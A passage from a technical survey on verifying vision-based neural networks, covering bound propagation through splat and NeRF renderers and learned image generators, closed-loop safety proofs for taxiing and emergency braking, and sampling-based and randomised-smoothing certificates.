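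Long, thin splats loosen the bounds because their covariance matrices are nearly singular, so small changes in a matrix cause large changes in its inverse. For one splat in the bulldozer scene, the entries of the covariance matrix varied by less than 0.004, but one entry of the inverse ranged from 37.9 to 51.9. Li and colleagues retrained the scene with a penalty on thin splats, and the bounds became much tighter. The tighter bounds don't apply to the original scene, because retraining produced a different collection of splats.

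Li and colleagues also compared AbstractSplat with the mesh method of Habeeb and colleagues on images of 49 by 49 pixels. In a street scene, the mesh method took 26 to 29 minutes and AbstractSplat took under 2 minutes. The advantage was smaller with the pine trees, where in one case AbstractSplat took 84 seconds and the mesh method took 110. AbstractSplat's largest gap at any pixel was usually smaller than the mesh method's, but its average gap was never smaller in the eight direct comparisons and was almost five times as large in two of them. Li and colleagues' claim that the speed-up preserves precision is therefore only partly true. The two programs also render slightly different scenes, because Li and colleagues made their splat scenes by training on pictures of the meshes. AbstractSplat's clearest advantage over the mesh method is that it lets the camera turn.

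Neither program needs texture lookup, because the mesh method blends colours from the corners of each triangle and AbstractSplat gives each splat a single colour. Splat scenes often use colours that change with the viewing direction to imitate reflections. AbstractSplat's single colours leave out this effect, so a wet runway would look equally bright from every side.

### Carrying the bounds through a network

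AbstractSplat computes bounds only as far as the rendered image. In a second paper with the main title *Abstract Rendering*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) pass the bounded images on to neural networks. They also cover neural radiance fields (NeRFs), another way to reconstruct a scene. A NeRF stores the scene in neural networks that return an opacity and a colour for any point in space. To draw a pixel, the renderer evaluates these networks at a series of points along a ray from the camera and blends the results.

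The points along a ray always come in the same order, so a NeRF needs no sorting. This allows a tighter way to bound the blending. In the usual formula, the opacity of a point near the camera appears in the terms for every point behind it, and a verifier may treat those appearances as if they could vary separately. Ji and colleagues start from the back of the ray and repeat one step for each point:

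$$\text{colour} \leftarrow a_i c_i + (1-a_i)\cdot\text{colour}.$$

The new formula uses each opacity at only one step of the calculation. In an example with five points whose opacities could each vary by 0.1 either way, the usual formula bounded the brightness between 0.780 and 1.029. The new one gave 0.826 to 0.926, and sampling found 0.831 to 0.922. The method also works for splats if their order is fixed, as it is when the camera moves without turning.

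Ji and colleagues' whole-image results don't support their claim that their bounds have an error of at most 3% compared with sampling. For the pine trees, the average gap was 0.27 with splats and 0.23 with the NeRF, compared with 0.06 from sampling.

The main experiment tests a ResNet image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The camera circles an aeroplane, a car or a truck at a fixed distance and height. The verifier divides the circle into short arcs, bounds the images from each arc, and uses CROWN to bound the network's scores. It certifies an arc if the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

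| Object and type of scene | Arcs | No error found by sampling | Certified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane, splats | 62,832 | 96.0% | 74.5% | 19 hours |
| Car, splats | 62,832 | 96.3% | 76.7% | 15 hours |
| Truck, splats | 62,832 | 71.8% | 31.9% | 16 hours |
| Aeroplane, NeRF | 3,142 | 25.6% | 22.8% | 1.6 hours |
| Car, NeRF | 3,142 | 75.9% | 42.1% | 2 hours |

These proofs cover a standard network and realistic pictures, which no earlier method in this line had achieved for turning cameras. On about three quarters of the circle around the aeroplane, the classifier is proved correct at every camera position, as long as the picture comes from the splat scene. In another 21.5% of the arcs, sampling found no error but the proof failed, either because the bounds are too loose or because the samples missed an error. The aeroplane results for splats and for the NeRF aren't comparable,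 because the NeRF camera was at a height of 36 metres instead of 10.

However, the arcs have to be extremely short. Each of the 62,832 arcs covers a ten-thousandth of a radian, or about 4 millimetres of camera movement at 40 metres from the aeroplane. Only that one angle varies.

Ji and colleagues ran two further tests in which the camera moved along a line. In one, a network estimated the camera's position and had to stay within 20% of the true value. For the aeroplane made of splats, the verifier certified 23.3% of the pieces, and sampling found no error in 52.4%. For the truck in a NeRF, the figures were 70.0% and 75.1%. In the other test, an object detector had to keep reporting a box with at least a set confidence, and the certified share ranged from 42.4% to 80.4%. This requirement is weak because the box can be anywhere, and the required confidence was only 0.12 in the NeRF scenes.

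All these proofs concern single images. Ji and colleagues describe the pipeline as open-loop, meaning the network's output doesn't affect where the camera goes next. They leave networks that control a vehicle to future work. The bounds also treat each pixel independently, so each interval image again contains impossible pictures.

### Bounding one object at a time

Bounding each object separately already works in a closed loop for simple scenes. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) treats an image as a stack of flat cut-outs on a background. Each cut-out has a picture and a mask that marks which pixels belong to it, and the system's state determines how the cut-out rotates and shifts.

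One test is Acrobot, a standard control problem with two arms joined end to end. The first arm turns about a fixed point by an angle $\theta_1$. If its length in the image is $r$ pixels, its tip is at $(r\cos\theta_1, r\sin\theta_1)$. The second arm turns by $\theta_2$ and shifts to that tip. Ranges of 45 to 50 degrees for $\theta_1$ and 10 to 13 degrees for $\theta_2$ therefore determine the set of possible images.

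The verifier first bounds each cut-out and its mask with DeepG, a tool for bounding rotated images. Rotating a stored image is a form of texture lookup, because each new pixel takes its colour from a computed position in the old image. DeepG therefore handles the operation that the mesh and splat methods avoid. The verifier then stacks the bounded cut-outs using the same kind of blending formula as for splats, but without sorting, because the order of the stack is fixed. Finally, CROWN carries the pixel bounds through the controller to bound its possible actions. These give a box that contains every possible next state, and the next step starts from that box.

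Estornell and colleagues tested this on Acrobot, a single pendulum, and CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole. The controllers were six-layer networks that took colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. The boxes stayed informative for several steps, then grew looser, especially for Acrobot's second arm. At the largest image size, bounding the images for one step took 4.3 seconds for the pendulum, 17.3 for CartPole and 26.2 for Acrobot.

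Larger images tended to give looser boxes. The controllers may have contributed to this as well as the image bounds, since each image size had its own controller, and a controller that reacts more sharply is harder to bound.

The test scenes are drawn by a program, so they are easy to split into parts. A street scene is harder to split because a turning car shows a different side, which rotating a flat cut-out cannot reproduce, and the car may pass in front of a pedestrian in one image and behind in the next. Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that the scene must split into meaningful objects and that real use would need a separate argument connecting the simulation to the world.

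### A learned scene with an explicit renderer

A splat scene has features of both a renderer and a learned generator. The program that draws it follows four stated steps, which a reader can check in an afternoon, and the camera's position and angles are scene parameters. But the scene itself is learned. Training adjusts the splats until their pictures match the example images, and nobody decides where each splat goes. Each splat has 13 learned numbers, so the airport scene has more than 11 million.

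These numbers are still easier to work with than a generator's latent variables, because every splat has a position in space. Li and colleagues selected the splats that form two trees and bounded the images for every shift of up to one metre in one direction. A reader can understand this input set as two trees that may stand up to a metre further along. In separate tests, they varied the trees' colour and opacity. Objects are harder to single out in a NeRF, because the scene is spread over the weights of its networks. Ji and colleagues varied only the hue or saturation of the whole scene.

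The proof covers the reconstruction, not the real place. If a thin cable didn't show up in the example images, the splat scene has no cable, and a proof that a drone avoids every obstacle in the scene doesn't cover the cable. The camera range may also include positions from which nobody took a picture. The rendered views from there may look nothing like the real place, but the bounds are still mathematically valid, and the verifier gives no warning. The lighting also stays as it was in the example images unless someone adds it as a parameter. Ji and colleagues list the accuracy of the reconstruction among their assumptions, and their renderings differ measurably from the example images. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) calls the soundness of both kinds of reconstruction an open question.

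Giving every splat a range of positions and colours could cover some reconstruction errors, such as a wall that is a few centimetres out of place. It would not cover a cable missing from the reconstruction, because small changes to existing splats cannot create a new object. It would also loosen bounds that are already loose.

Several of the test scenes don't come from real places. Li and colleagues made the pine-tree and street scenes from pictures of meshes and the airport scene from a simulator, so proofs that use them are about models of synthetic scenes. The garden and tree stump scenes come from real places, but the proofs about networks don't use them.

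## Computing bounds through a learned generator

A learned generator spares the verifier most of the trouble that a renderer causes. It has no division by depth, no surfaces to sort and no texture lookup. It consists of much the same operations as the network under test, so researchers can connect the two end to end and give the result to an existing verifier as a single network. In the taxiing example, the joined network is

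$$h(y,\theta,z_1,z_2) = f\big(g(y,\theta,z_1,z_2)\big),$$

with four inputs: the crosstrack position, the heading error and two latent variables. The image has become a hidden layer of 128 values. Every layer of the generator can loosen the bounds, so much depends on how small a generator can be and still draw a useful picture.

### Taxiing with a small copy of a GAN

Katz and colleagues trained their generator on 10,000 X-Plane images, taken at random positions up to 11 metres either side of the centreline and random headings up to 30 degrees off its direction. All the images show the same 200-metre stretch of runway, and they left other weather and times of day for future work. The generator therefore had no examples of a crossing runway or of a shadow that moves during the afternoon, two of the conditions under which TaxiNet failed in tests by Fremont and colleagues.

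The first generator was a convolutional GAN. Most verifiers required fully connected networks with ReLUs, so Katz and colleagues trained a smaller network of that type to copy it. For random states $s$ and latent values $z$, training minimised the average of

$$\|G_{\text{large}}(z,s) - G_{\text{small}}(z,s)\|_1 - 0.007\,D\big(G_{\text{small}}(z,s),s\big),$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of how likely the image is to be real. The first term makes the copy match the original pixel by pixel, and the second rewards convincing images. The copy has four hidden layers of 256 units. Only the copy takes part in the proof, so a copying error can make the images less realistic but can't make the proof wrong about the images the copy produces.

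Cutting the range of both latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8 to remove artefacts discards 36% of the latent values used in training. Katz and colleagues report that the generator could still match the training images about as well as before.

Dividing position and heading into 128 intervals each gives 16,384 cells of about 17 centimetres by 0.47 degrees. For each cell, the verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all permitted latent values. It bounds the steering angle directly because errors in $\hat y$ and $\hat\theta$ can offset each other, which separate bounds on the two estimates would not account for.

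The verifier computes bounds with a modified version of DeepZ, a bound propagation tool that writes each value in the network as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns between $-1$ and $1$. Because the unknowns are shared, the tool tracks how values vary together. To tighten the bounds, the verifier splits the inputs. Suppose it is computing the smallest steering angle in a cell, and one sampled point gives $-2.0$ degrees. If DeepZ shows that the angle is at least $-1.8$ degrees throughout some part of the cell, that part can't contain the minimum, and the verifier discards it. It halves the remaining parts and repeats until it has bounded the minimum to within 0.0001.

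The closed-loop analysis built on these steering ranges shows that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if the heading error is reasonably small. The undecided cells on the runway are near the edges, with the aircraft pointing outwards, and it probably has no time to turn.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the aircraft ends up near the centreline. From every start within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of its direction, the set of reachable cells shrinks and stops changing after 16 seconds. The aircraft can still leave the runway along the way. Even if both estimates are perfect, an aircraft at the edge pointing 10 degrees outwards gets a steering angle of $-11.8$ degrees and, by the equations of motion, runs about 35 centimetres past the edge before turning back.

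### Line segments in latent space

GenProve, the tool from Mirman and colleagues' work on head rotation, is applied to face classifiers, which have no vehicle state to divide into cells. Its input set is a line segment between two latent points, which keeps the problem small because the only input is the position along the segment. A ReLU network maps the segment to a chain of straight pieces, and a large network soon produces too many pieces to track. GenProve therefore encloses some of them in boxes, which keeps the computation manageable but adds points that aren't on the chain.

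GenProve can also bound the probability that a random point on the segment gives a correctly classified image, which is easier than proving that every point does. If the pieces that certainly pass make up 95% of the segment, the probability is at least 95%, and the verifier needn't decide the rest. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio, 2023) reports that, without this relaxation, GenProve proved 23.8% of the queries for a classifier with 64,000 activations.

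Hanspal and Lomuscio leave the generator out of the calculation altogether. They cut the classifier in two. The early layers $q$ turn an image into a list of features, and the late layers $t$ turn the features into an answer. On top of the features they train an invertible layer $e$, so that an image $x$ has the latent description $z = e(q(x))$. A decoder learns to rebuild images from $z$, but the proof goes from $z$ back to the features, and the property is that

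$$t\big(e^{-1}(z)\big)\ \text{gives the same answer for every}\ z \in Z.$$

They tested this on a gender classifier for 64 by 64 pixel photographs, using 100 segments that each joined two images differing by a flip of the head. For comparison, they also verified the usual combination of decoder and classifier.

| What the verifier handled | Activations | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided | Average time per proof |
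|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder and classifier | 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 s |
| Deeper decoder and classifier | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 s |
| ResNet-18 decoder and classifier | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 | none proved |
| Inverted layer and end of classifier | 64 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 s |
| Inverted layer and more of the classifier | 1,300 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 s |

The method works equally well on larger images, because the calculation no longer includes the image. At 128 by 128 pixels, it proved 95 or 96 of the 100 segments in under two seconds each. It also proved 92 to 96 segments for classifiers built on ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network.

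These are large gains in speed, but the success rates in the table don't measure the same thing. The segments joined the same pairs of photographs throughout, but the small decoder led to 39 counterexamples and the fastest version of the new method led to one, so the sets between the photographs must differ. The fastest version also includes only the last 64 of the classifier's 6,000 activations. The early layers help define the set, but the proof doesn't cover how they respond to a real head partway through the turn. For three other collections of images, Hanspal and Lomuscio measured how far intermediate versions of an image lay from the segment. Most were much closer than in an untrained latent space, which is encouraging, but these measurements don't bound the distance.

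They acknowledge the concern that the network helps to define its own test, and reply that one can think of its early layers as a separate encoder. This describes the set fairly, but the proof still doesn't cover those layers. The same gap appears in the counterexamples. When the decoder turned them into images of faces, only 34% still changed the full classifier's answer, although a short search near each of the others found a genuine counterexample.

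A line segment is also about as small as a latent set can be. When Hanspal and Lomuscio let all 32 latent variables vary at once, they could prove fewer than 10% of the queries, and only for changes of up to 0.01.

### Rounding errors in a moving vehicle

A proof about a vehicle must cover whole boxes of states, and its bounds loosen over many steps. Some of the looseness in the taxiing proof does not come from the images. To find the largest possible next heading, the proof combines the largest heading error in a cell with the largest steering angle. The two would not normally occur together, because a large heading error makes the controller steer the other way. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2025) removes most of this looseness by adding the equations of motion to the joined network, so that the verifier bounds the next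 state directly.

For taxiing, this failed at first because the bounds on the steering angle were so loose that they included 90 degrees, where the tangent in the equations of motion is infinite. Cai and colleagues switched to an exact analysis of the network, combined with a linear approximation of the motion and a bound on the approximation's error.

The taxiing proof also rounds the set of reachable states outwards to whole cells after every step. To do this less often, Cai and colleagues chain several copies of the control loop into one large network and round only at the end. With two copies, the region in which the aircraft finally settles shrank from 661 cells to 240. (In their rerun, the original method needed 22 seconds to settle, not the 16 that Katz and colleagues report, so the exact time seems to depend on details of the implementation.)

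The harder test is emergency braking in CARLA. A car approaches a stopped vehicle from up to 60 metres away at up to 30 metres per second, and must stop before the distance reaches zero. Twenty times a second, a perception network estimates the distance from a 32 by 32 pixel grey image. A second network uses that estimate and the true speed to choose a braking command $u$ between 0 and 1, and the car then slows at $2.53 + 5.40u$ metres per second squared. A GAN generates the image from the distance and four latent variables. A 100 by 100 grid divides the states into cells of 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second.

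In some of these states, the car is too close to stop in time. At 30 metres per second, it needs about 57 metres to stop even with full braking. By the same calculation, a collision is unavoidable in nearly a third of the state space, so no verifier could have proved much more than two thirds of the cells safe.

Rounding makes the bounds far too loose here because the car moves so little in each step of a twentieth of a second. A car almost 60 metres from the obstacle, travelling at up to 0.3 metres per second, moves at most 1.5 centimetres in one step, which may take it just into the next cell. Without braking, it loses only 0.13 metres per second in that step. After rounding, it could be anywhere in the next cell and could again be travelling at 0.3 metres per second. After about 100 such steps, the verifier can't exclude a collision.

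Cai and colleagues could not prove any cell safe when they rounded after every step. They proved 384 cells safe when they rounded after every second step, and 2,669 when they rounded after every third. Random simulations found collisions from 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. A chain of four copies was too large to be practical.

Running the controller less often lets the car move further between roundings. Reducing the rate from 20 decisions per second to 5 cut the undecided share from 38.7% to 3.5%, which made the controller easier to prove safe, but it also raised the number of cells with known collisions by 4.4%.

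### Closing the remaining cells

In 2026, Akinwande and colleagues decided all 3,868 open cells, using the same GAN and the same controller at the full 20 decisions per second. One contained a collision, and the rest were safe. The final count was 6,536 cells verified and 3,464 falsified.

The procedure first simulates 5,000 random starts per cell to look for collisions. If it finds none, it bounds the reachable states step by step, without rounding them to the grid, until the car must have stopped. If the bounds are too loose, it divides the cell into as many as 36 smaller boxes (144 for three difficult cells) and tries again. This settled 2,759 cells.

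Most of the other cells needed backward analysis. Bounds on the car's future grow looser with every step, so the last steps are the hardest. Backward analysis starts from the collision and computes every state from which the car could still collide in the time remaining. If the forward bounds at some intermediate step contain none of those states, the cell is safe and the verifier can skip the remaining steps. This settled 3,774 cells. Chaining several steps into one network, the main idea of Cai and colleagues, settled only three, and Akinwande and colleagues say they don't yet know why it helped so little.

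The computation took 1,043 GPU-hours, about 1,030 of them on the cells that had been open and fewer than 10 on the 2,669 cells already known to be safe. The bounds use ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and Akinwande and colleagues don't claim that the bounds account for every rounding error in the software.

The benchmark itself has a more serious limitation. According to an appendix to the 2024 preprint by Cai and colleagues, the four latent variables are drawn from a standard normal distribution, but the proof covers only values between $-0.01$ and $0.01$ for each. A normal draw falls in that range 0.8% of the time, and all four do so about four times in a billion. The GAN may be able to generate many different scenes at a given distance, but the proof covers hardly more than one of them. Complete verification of the benchmark is therefore an achievement in computing bounds but provides little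 assurance about changes in the scene.

### Latent variables with a physical meaning

The range from $-0.01$ to $0.01$ also has no meaning in terms of light or weather. Akinwande and colleagues therefore built a new generator, called a stochastic world model, whose latent variables are physical quantities. They recorded 13,056 colour images on 240 CARLA drives, trained the generator on 150 drives and kept the other 90 for validation and testing. Each drive had its own sun altitude, between 0 and 90 degrees, which they recorded with every image and used as the generator's only latent variable.

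The generator first computes a stack of feature maps (grids of intermediate values) from the state alone. The latent variable then scales and shifts each map as a whole:

$$h \;\mapsto\; \big(1+\gamma(z)\big)\,h + \beta(z),$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are straight-line functions of $z$. This happens once on the last stack of maps and once on the image they produce. The state determines where things are, and the sun's altitude changes how they look.

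For a verifier, the only unusual operation is the product of two quantities that both vary. If the scale $a = 1+\gamma(z)$ is at least $a_{\min}$ and the feature $h$ is at least $h_{\min}$, then $(a-a_{\min})(h-h_{\min})$ can't be negative. Multiplying this out gives

$$ah \;\ge\; a_{\min}h + h_{\min}a - a_{\min}h_{\min},$$

which is a linear lower bound of the kind that bound propagation needs. The other corners of the range give a second lower bound and two upper bounds in the same way.

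The generator has only 28,591 parameters, yet it reproduced unseen CARLA images more closely than a GAN 130 times its size. But its design limits how the image can change with the sun's altitude. For a given state, the first scaling makes each pixel a straight-line function of altitude, and the second makes it a quadratic one, apart from a final function that squeezes the result into the permitted range. As the sun climbs, a pixel can therefore switch between brightening and darkening at most once. A shadow whose edge sweeps across the road would have to appear as a gradual fading, so the generator would draw moving shadows like the one that confused TaxiNet badly.

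The proof also lets the sun's altitude change freely between images, so the sun could jump from the horizon to directly overhead in a twentieth of a second. This doesn't invalidate the proof, because it only adds impossible sequences, but it may make some cells harder to verify.

With this generator, Akinwande and colleagues verified 4,677 cells and falsified 3,498 in 550 GPU-hours. Another 1,825 cells remained open, 1,822 of them because the procedure had not yet reached them. The researchers estimate that the complete run would need about 3,600 GPU-hours, based on the grey benchmark, where the last fifth of the cells took most of the time. The proofs cover this car on this simulated road, with the sun anywhere from the horizon to overhead, as far as the generator draws those conditions correctly. Nobody could describe what the GAN's latent box covers in such physical terms.

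### One image per state

In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues instead remove the latent variables. Their generator takes only the state as input and always produces the same image for a given state. They argue that latent variables are useful for generating varied images, but in a proof they only add images that the camera would never record.

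Training has two goals. The generator should reproduce the pixels that matter to the controller, which Geng and colleagues find by covering small patches of the image and measuring how much the controller's action changes. It should also make the controller act as it does on the real image $I$, so the loss includes the term

$$\|C(\hat I) - C(I)\|^2,$$

where $C$ is the controller and $\hat I$ the generated image. In one of their tests, a cart that must climb a hill, this term reduced the average error in the action from 0.248 to 0.018.

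The reasoning is sensible, since the images affect the vehicle only through the controller. But the term ties the generator to the controller under test, so a proof about a retrained controller would need a new generator or at least a new comparison. If the term is weighted too heavily, the images deteriorate while the actions stay accurate. At the highest weight tested, the image error was 3 to 11 times as large as without the term. Geng and colleagues note that the generator then fits the controller instead of the camera, and they use a weight a thousand times smaller. Akinwande and colleagues never adjust their generator to the controller.

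In four control tasks, including a braking system in CARLA, the range of possible safety margins was 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. Some of this gain comes from proving less. If the image depends only on the state, as in a simple game drawn by a program, the GAN's extra images are spurious, and removing them does not weaken the proof. On a road where the light changes, the extra images may be ones the proof should cover. A generator with one image per distance cannot show the same distance at both noon and dusk, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that it may work poorly with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting.

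Even without latent variables, a four-dimensional state space is hard to divide, because halving a cell in every dimension produces 16 smaller ones. Geng and colleagues therefore halve only one dimension at a time. They simulate the vehicle from the middle of each half and choose the dimension for which the controller's actions differ most. In a cart-and-pole balancing task, this method often picks the cart's speed, which isn't visible in any single image but affects all the later ones. After 800 seconds, 8% of the starting states were undecided, compared with 22% when the verifier halved every dimension. For the braking system, which also had unknown brake strength and drag, 56% were still undecided.

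### What larger networks cost

Geng and colleagues compared their bounds with simulated trajectories and attributed 67% to 78% of the excess width, on average, to the generator and controller, and the rest to the equations of motion. The generator and controller's share rose with the size of the starting box, up to 96%. Tighter methods are slower. For the braking system, one tool produced bounds almost two thirds narrower than those from their usual tool, but took 98 seconds per box instead of 2.

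This puts modern vision networks at a disadvantage. Many of them use attention, an operation in which the network computes from the image itself how much weight each part should get. Attention multiplies and divides quantities that all vary with the input, and the bounds on such operations are loose. Akinwande and colleagues verified the same block of states with three perception networks, allowing 10 GPU-hours for each:

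| Perception network | Parameters | Cells verified | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Attention, small | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Attention, original size | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 m |

At the same size and accuracy, attention cut the number of verified cells by more than half. The large attention network estimates distances more than twice as accurately as the others, so an engineer would want to install it, but it is also by far the hardest to verify. The colour result with 4,677 verified cells used the convolutional network.

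The benchmark's original colour generator, a GAN with 3.86 million parameters, also uses attention. At 20 decisions per second, the verification problem with this GAN did not fit in the memory of an H100, a large data-centre GPU. Cai and colleagues chained three steps of the same type of system at 10 decisions per second. They verified 5,707 cells and left 7.8% undecided, but their latent range was again only ±0.01.

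Image sizes have grown slowly, from 8 by 16 pixels in the taxiing proof to 32 by 32 for emergency braking. Geng and colleagues reached 96 by 96 with greyscale images, small networks and no latent variables. A distant pedestrian could be too small to appear at any of these sizes.

All of these closed-loop proofs use generators that produce an image in a single pass. The most realistic image generators are often diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many passes. In the standard design, the noise has as many entries as the image, so letting it vary would reintroduce the thousands of inputs that the joined network was meant to avoid. Fixing the noise would leave only the state as input, as in the deterministic generator, but the bounds would still have to stay useful through every pass.

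Video generators generate successive frames together, so they could rule out sequences in which the sun jumps across the sky between two images. Cai and colleagues name them as a next step, along with sharper images and wider latent ranges, and expect all three to need verifiers that scale better than theirs.

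## Guarantees from sampling either source

Nobody can yet compute useful bounds for a game engine like X-Plane or a generator of photorealistic video, but anyone who has such a program can draw as many random images from it as they like. By testing a network on enough of these images, they can put an upper limit on the network's failure rate that holds with a chosen confidence.

### Counting failures

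Suppose a network fails on a share $p$ of the images a source produces. The chance that $n$ independent random images include no failure is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is above 0.1%, this chance is less than $0.999^n$, which falls below 5% once

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2994.2.$$

If a network processes 2,995 images without a failure, we can exclude a failure rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence. This means that a network with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing the test. If one image fails, the test needs about 4,740 images in total to support the same limit.

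Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% takes 13,809 images, less than five times as many as 95% requires. Ruling out lower failure rates takes far more images. Even at 95% confidence, excluding a rate above one in a million takes about 3 million.

The images must be independent draws. Consecutive frames of a drive show nearly the same scene, so a closed-loop test must count whole runs, not frames. At 30 seconds each, 2,995 taxiing runs take 25 hours of simulated time. Runs that VerifAI chose while searching for failures don't count as random draws, and neither do images that the developer has already used to retrain the network. CARLA's poor repeatability matters less here than in a proof, because each run samples the simulator's unlisted variation along with the listed parameters. The limit therefore covers both, provided the variation stays the same.

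The limit applies to the average failure rate, so it doesn't rule out any particular failure. A car that takes 20 images a second and misreads 0.1% of them misreads one every 50 seconds on average. The misread images could also all show the same thing, such as a pedestrian in a wheelchair.

The limit also holds only for the distribution that supplied the samples. The taxiing program described earlier draws times evenly between 6 am and 6 pm. Suppose a network fails only in the first 30 seconds after 6 am. Those seconds make up 0.07% of the draws, so the failure rate is below 0.1%, but the network would fail every day on an aircraft that always taxis at 6 am.

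If we know how two distributions differ, we can adjust the limit. A third of the taxiing program's scenes are rainy. At an airport where 90% are rainy and nothing else differs, each rainy scene is 2.7 times as likely, so the limit rises from 0.1% to at most 0.27%.

### Adding noise to the scene

Randomised smoothing uses samples to support a claim about every scene in a region, but the claim is about a modified classifier. To classify a scene $s$, the smoothed classifier adds random noise to the scene parameters many times, has the source draw each altered scene, and returns the most common answer:

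$$F(s) = \arg\max_c\ P\big(f(g(s+\varepsilon)) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose the only parameter is the camera's position along a line, the noise has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 10 centimetres, and 90% of the noisy views get the answer "chair". In the worst case, all the other answers come from one end of the bell curve, the 10% that lies more than 1.28 standard deviations to one side. If the camera moves 12.8 centimetres that way, half the curve lies in the region with the wrong answers. At any shorter distance, "chair" keeps its majority. In general, if the most common answer has a share of at least $p_A$, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every scene within

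$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations. The formula needs nothing about $f$ or $g$ except $p_A$, and sampling gives a lower limit for $p_A$ at a chosen confidence.

The theorem, which *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) credits to Cohen and colleagues, originally concerned noise added to pixels. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, extended it to parameters such as the angle by which a stored image is rotated. They had to account for the way each rotation rounds and blends pixels, so that rotating an image by 10 degrees and then by 5 doesn't give exactly the same pixels as rotating it by 15. Similarly, according to *TSS* (2020), two successive shifts of a stored image can differ from the single combined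 shift if black fills the gap at the edge. A renderer avoids this problem because it draws every view directly from the scene.

Smoothing works best for parameters that don't affect the correct answer. For example, moving the camera 10 centimetres doesn't change the correct label for a chair. But if a network estimates a taxiing aircraft's position, averaging over positions mixes images with different correct answers.

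### Certificates for corrupted photographs

Wong and Kolter smoothed over the latent variables of their CVAE, the generator that adds fog, blur and other corruptions to a photograph. Their procedure generates 100 randomly corrupted versions of the photograph and records the classifier's most common answer. It then generates 10,000 new versions, counts how many get that answer, and computes a lower limit for $p_A$. If the limit is above one half, the procedure returns the answer with its radius, and otherwise it abstains. The second batch must be new because counting the images used to select the answer would bias the result in its favour. Each photograph has a 0.1% chance of getting a false certificate.

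Even if all 10,000 answers agree, the lower limit for $p_A$ is about 0.9993, which gives a radius of 3.2 standard deviations. Wong and Kolter worked backwards from this maximum to choose three noise levels whose largest possible radii, 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, contain a quarter, a half and three quarters of the encoded corruptions. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test photographs that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly and certified.

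| Noise level | Correct on clean photographs | Certified at 2.7 | Certified at 3.9 | Certified at 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 93.8% | 34.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.22 | 94.0% | 66.1% | 15.3% | 0% |
| 3.19 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 39.4% | 0% |

The set of radius 3.9 contains most of the defocus blur and JPEG compression but no snow, frost or fog. Wong and Kolter suggest that certification fails at radius 10.2 because the random latent vectors, about 23 long by their figure, lie near the edge of the set at 28. The vectors may be much longer than that, because their decoder takes 500 latent variables and noise with standard deviation 3.19 in each gives a typical length of about 71. Most of the votes would then come from images outside the set.

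They also trained a smoothed network to label the material at each pixel under changing light, using the generator they had trained on photographs of real scenes. The network labelled only 30.7% of pixels correctly and certified 12.4% at radius 7.35, which contains half of the encoded lighting changes.

Using such a certificate on the road would be difficult. To label a foggy version of a photograph, the smoothed classifier needs the generator, the clear photograph, and the latent point for the fog. A car in fog has the foggy photograph but not the clear one or the latent point. It could give the foggy photograph to the generator instead. But corrupting a foggy photograph further doesn't produce the same images as varying the fog in a clear one, so the certificate wouldn't apply.

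### Shaking the camera in a simulated room

With a renderer, the noise can have a unit that people understand. In *Robustness Certification of Visual Perception Models via Camera Motion Smoothing*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022) added noise to a camera's position and angle. They used the simulator Webots to build a dataset called MetaRoom, with 20 household objects, each on a small table in an empty room 3 metres square. They recorded each room as a cloud of coloured points about 2.5 millimetres apart. To draw a view, a program projects the points onto the image and keeps the nearest one at each pixel.

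The experiments computed a radius at 99% confidence for each of 120 test images by classifying the views from 1,000 random camera movements per image. The theorem allows the camera to shift in three directions and turn about one fixed axis at the same time, but the experiments varied only one of these quantities at a time. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer classifier, which was trained on views with similar movements.

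| Camera movement | Certified range | Correct without movement | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards or away from the object | ±10 cm | 86.7% | 81.7% |
| Sideways | ±5 cm | 86.7% | 70.8% |
| Up or down | ±5 cm | 94.2% | 89.2% |
| Rolling | ±7° | 95.0% | 88.3% |
| Tilting up or down | ±2.5° | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| Turning left or right | ±2.5° | 99.2% | 96.7% |

The standard deviation of the noise equalled the certified range in every row, so a certificate required the correct answer to receive about 84% of the votes.

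These ranges are far wider than those bound propagation can handle in the same rooms. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a MetaRoom benchmark for deterministic verifiers, with networks of four and six layers. In this benchmark the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees, one ten-thousandth of the amounts in the corresponding rows of the table. However, the benchmark uses ordinary classifiers that can label a single image.

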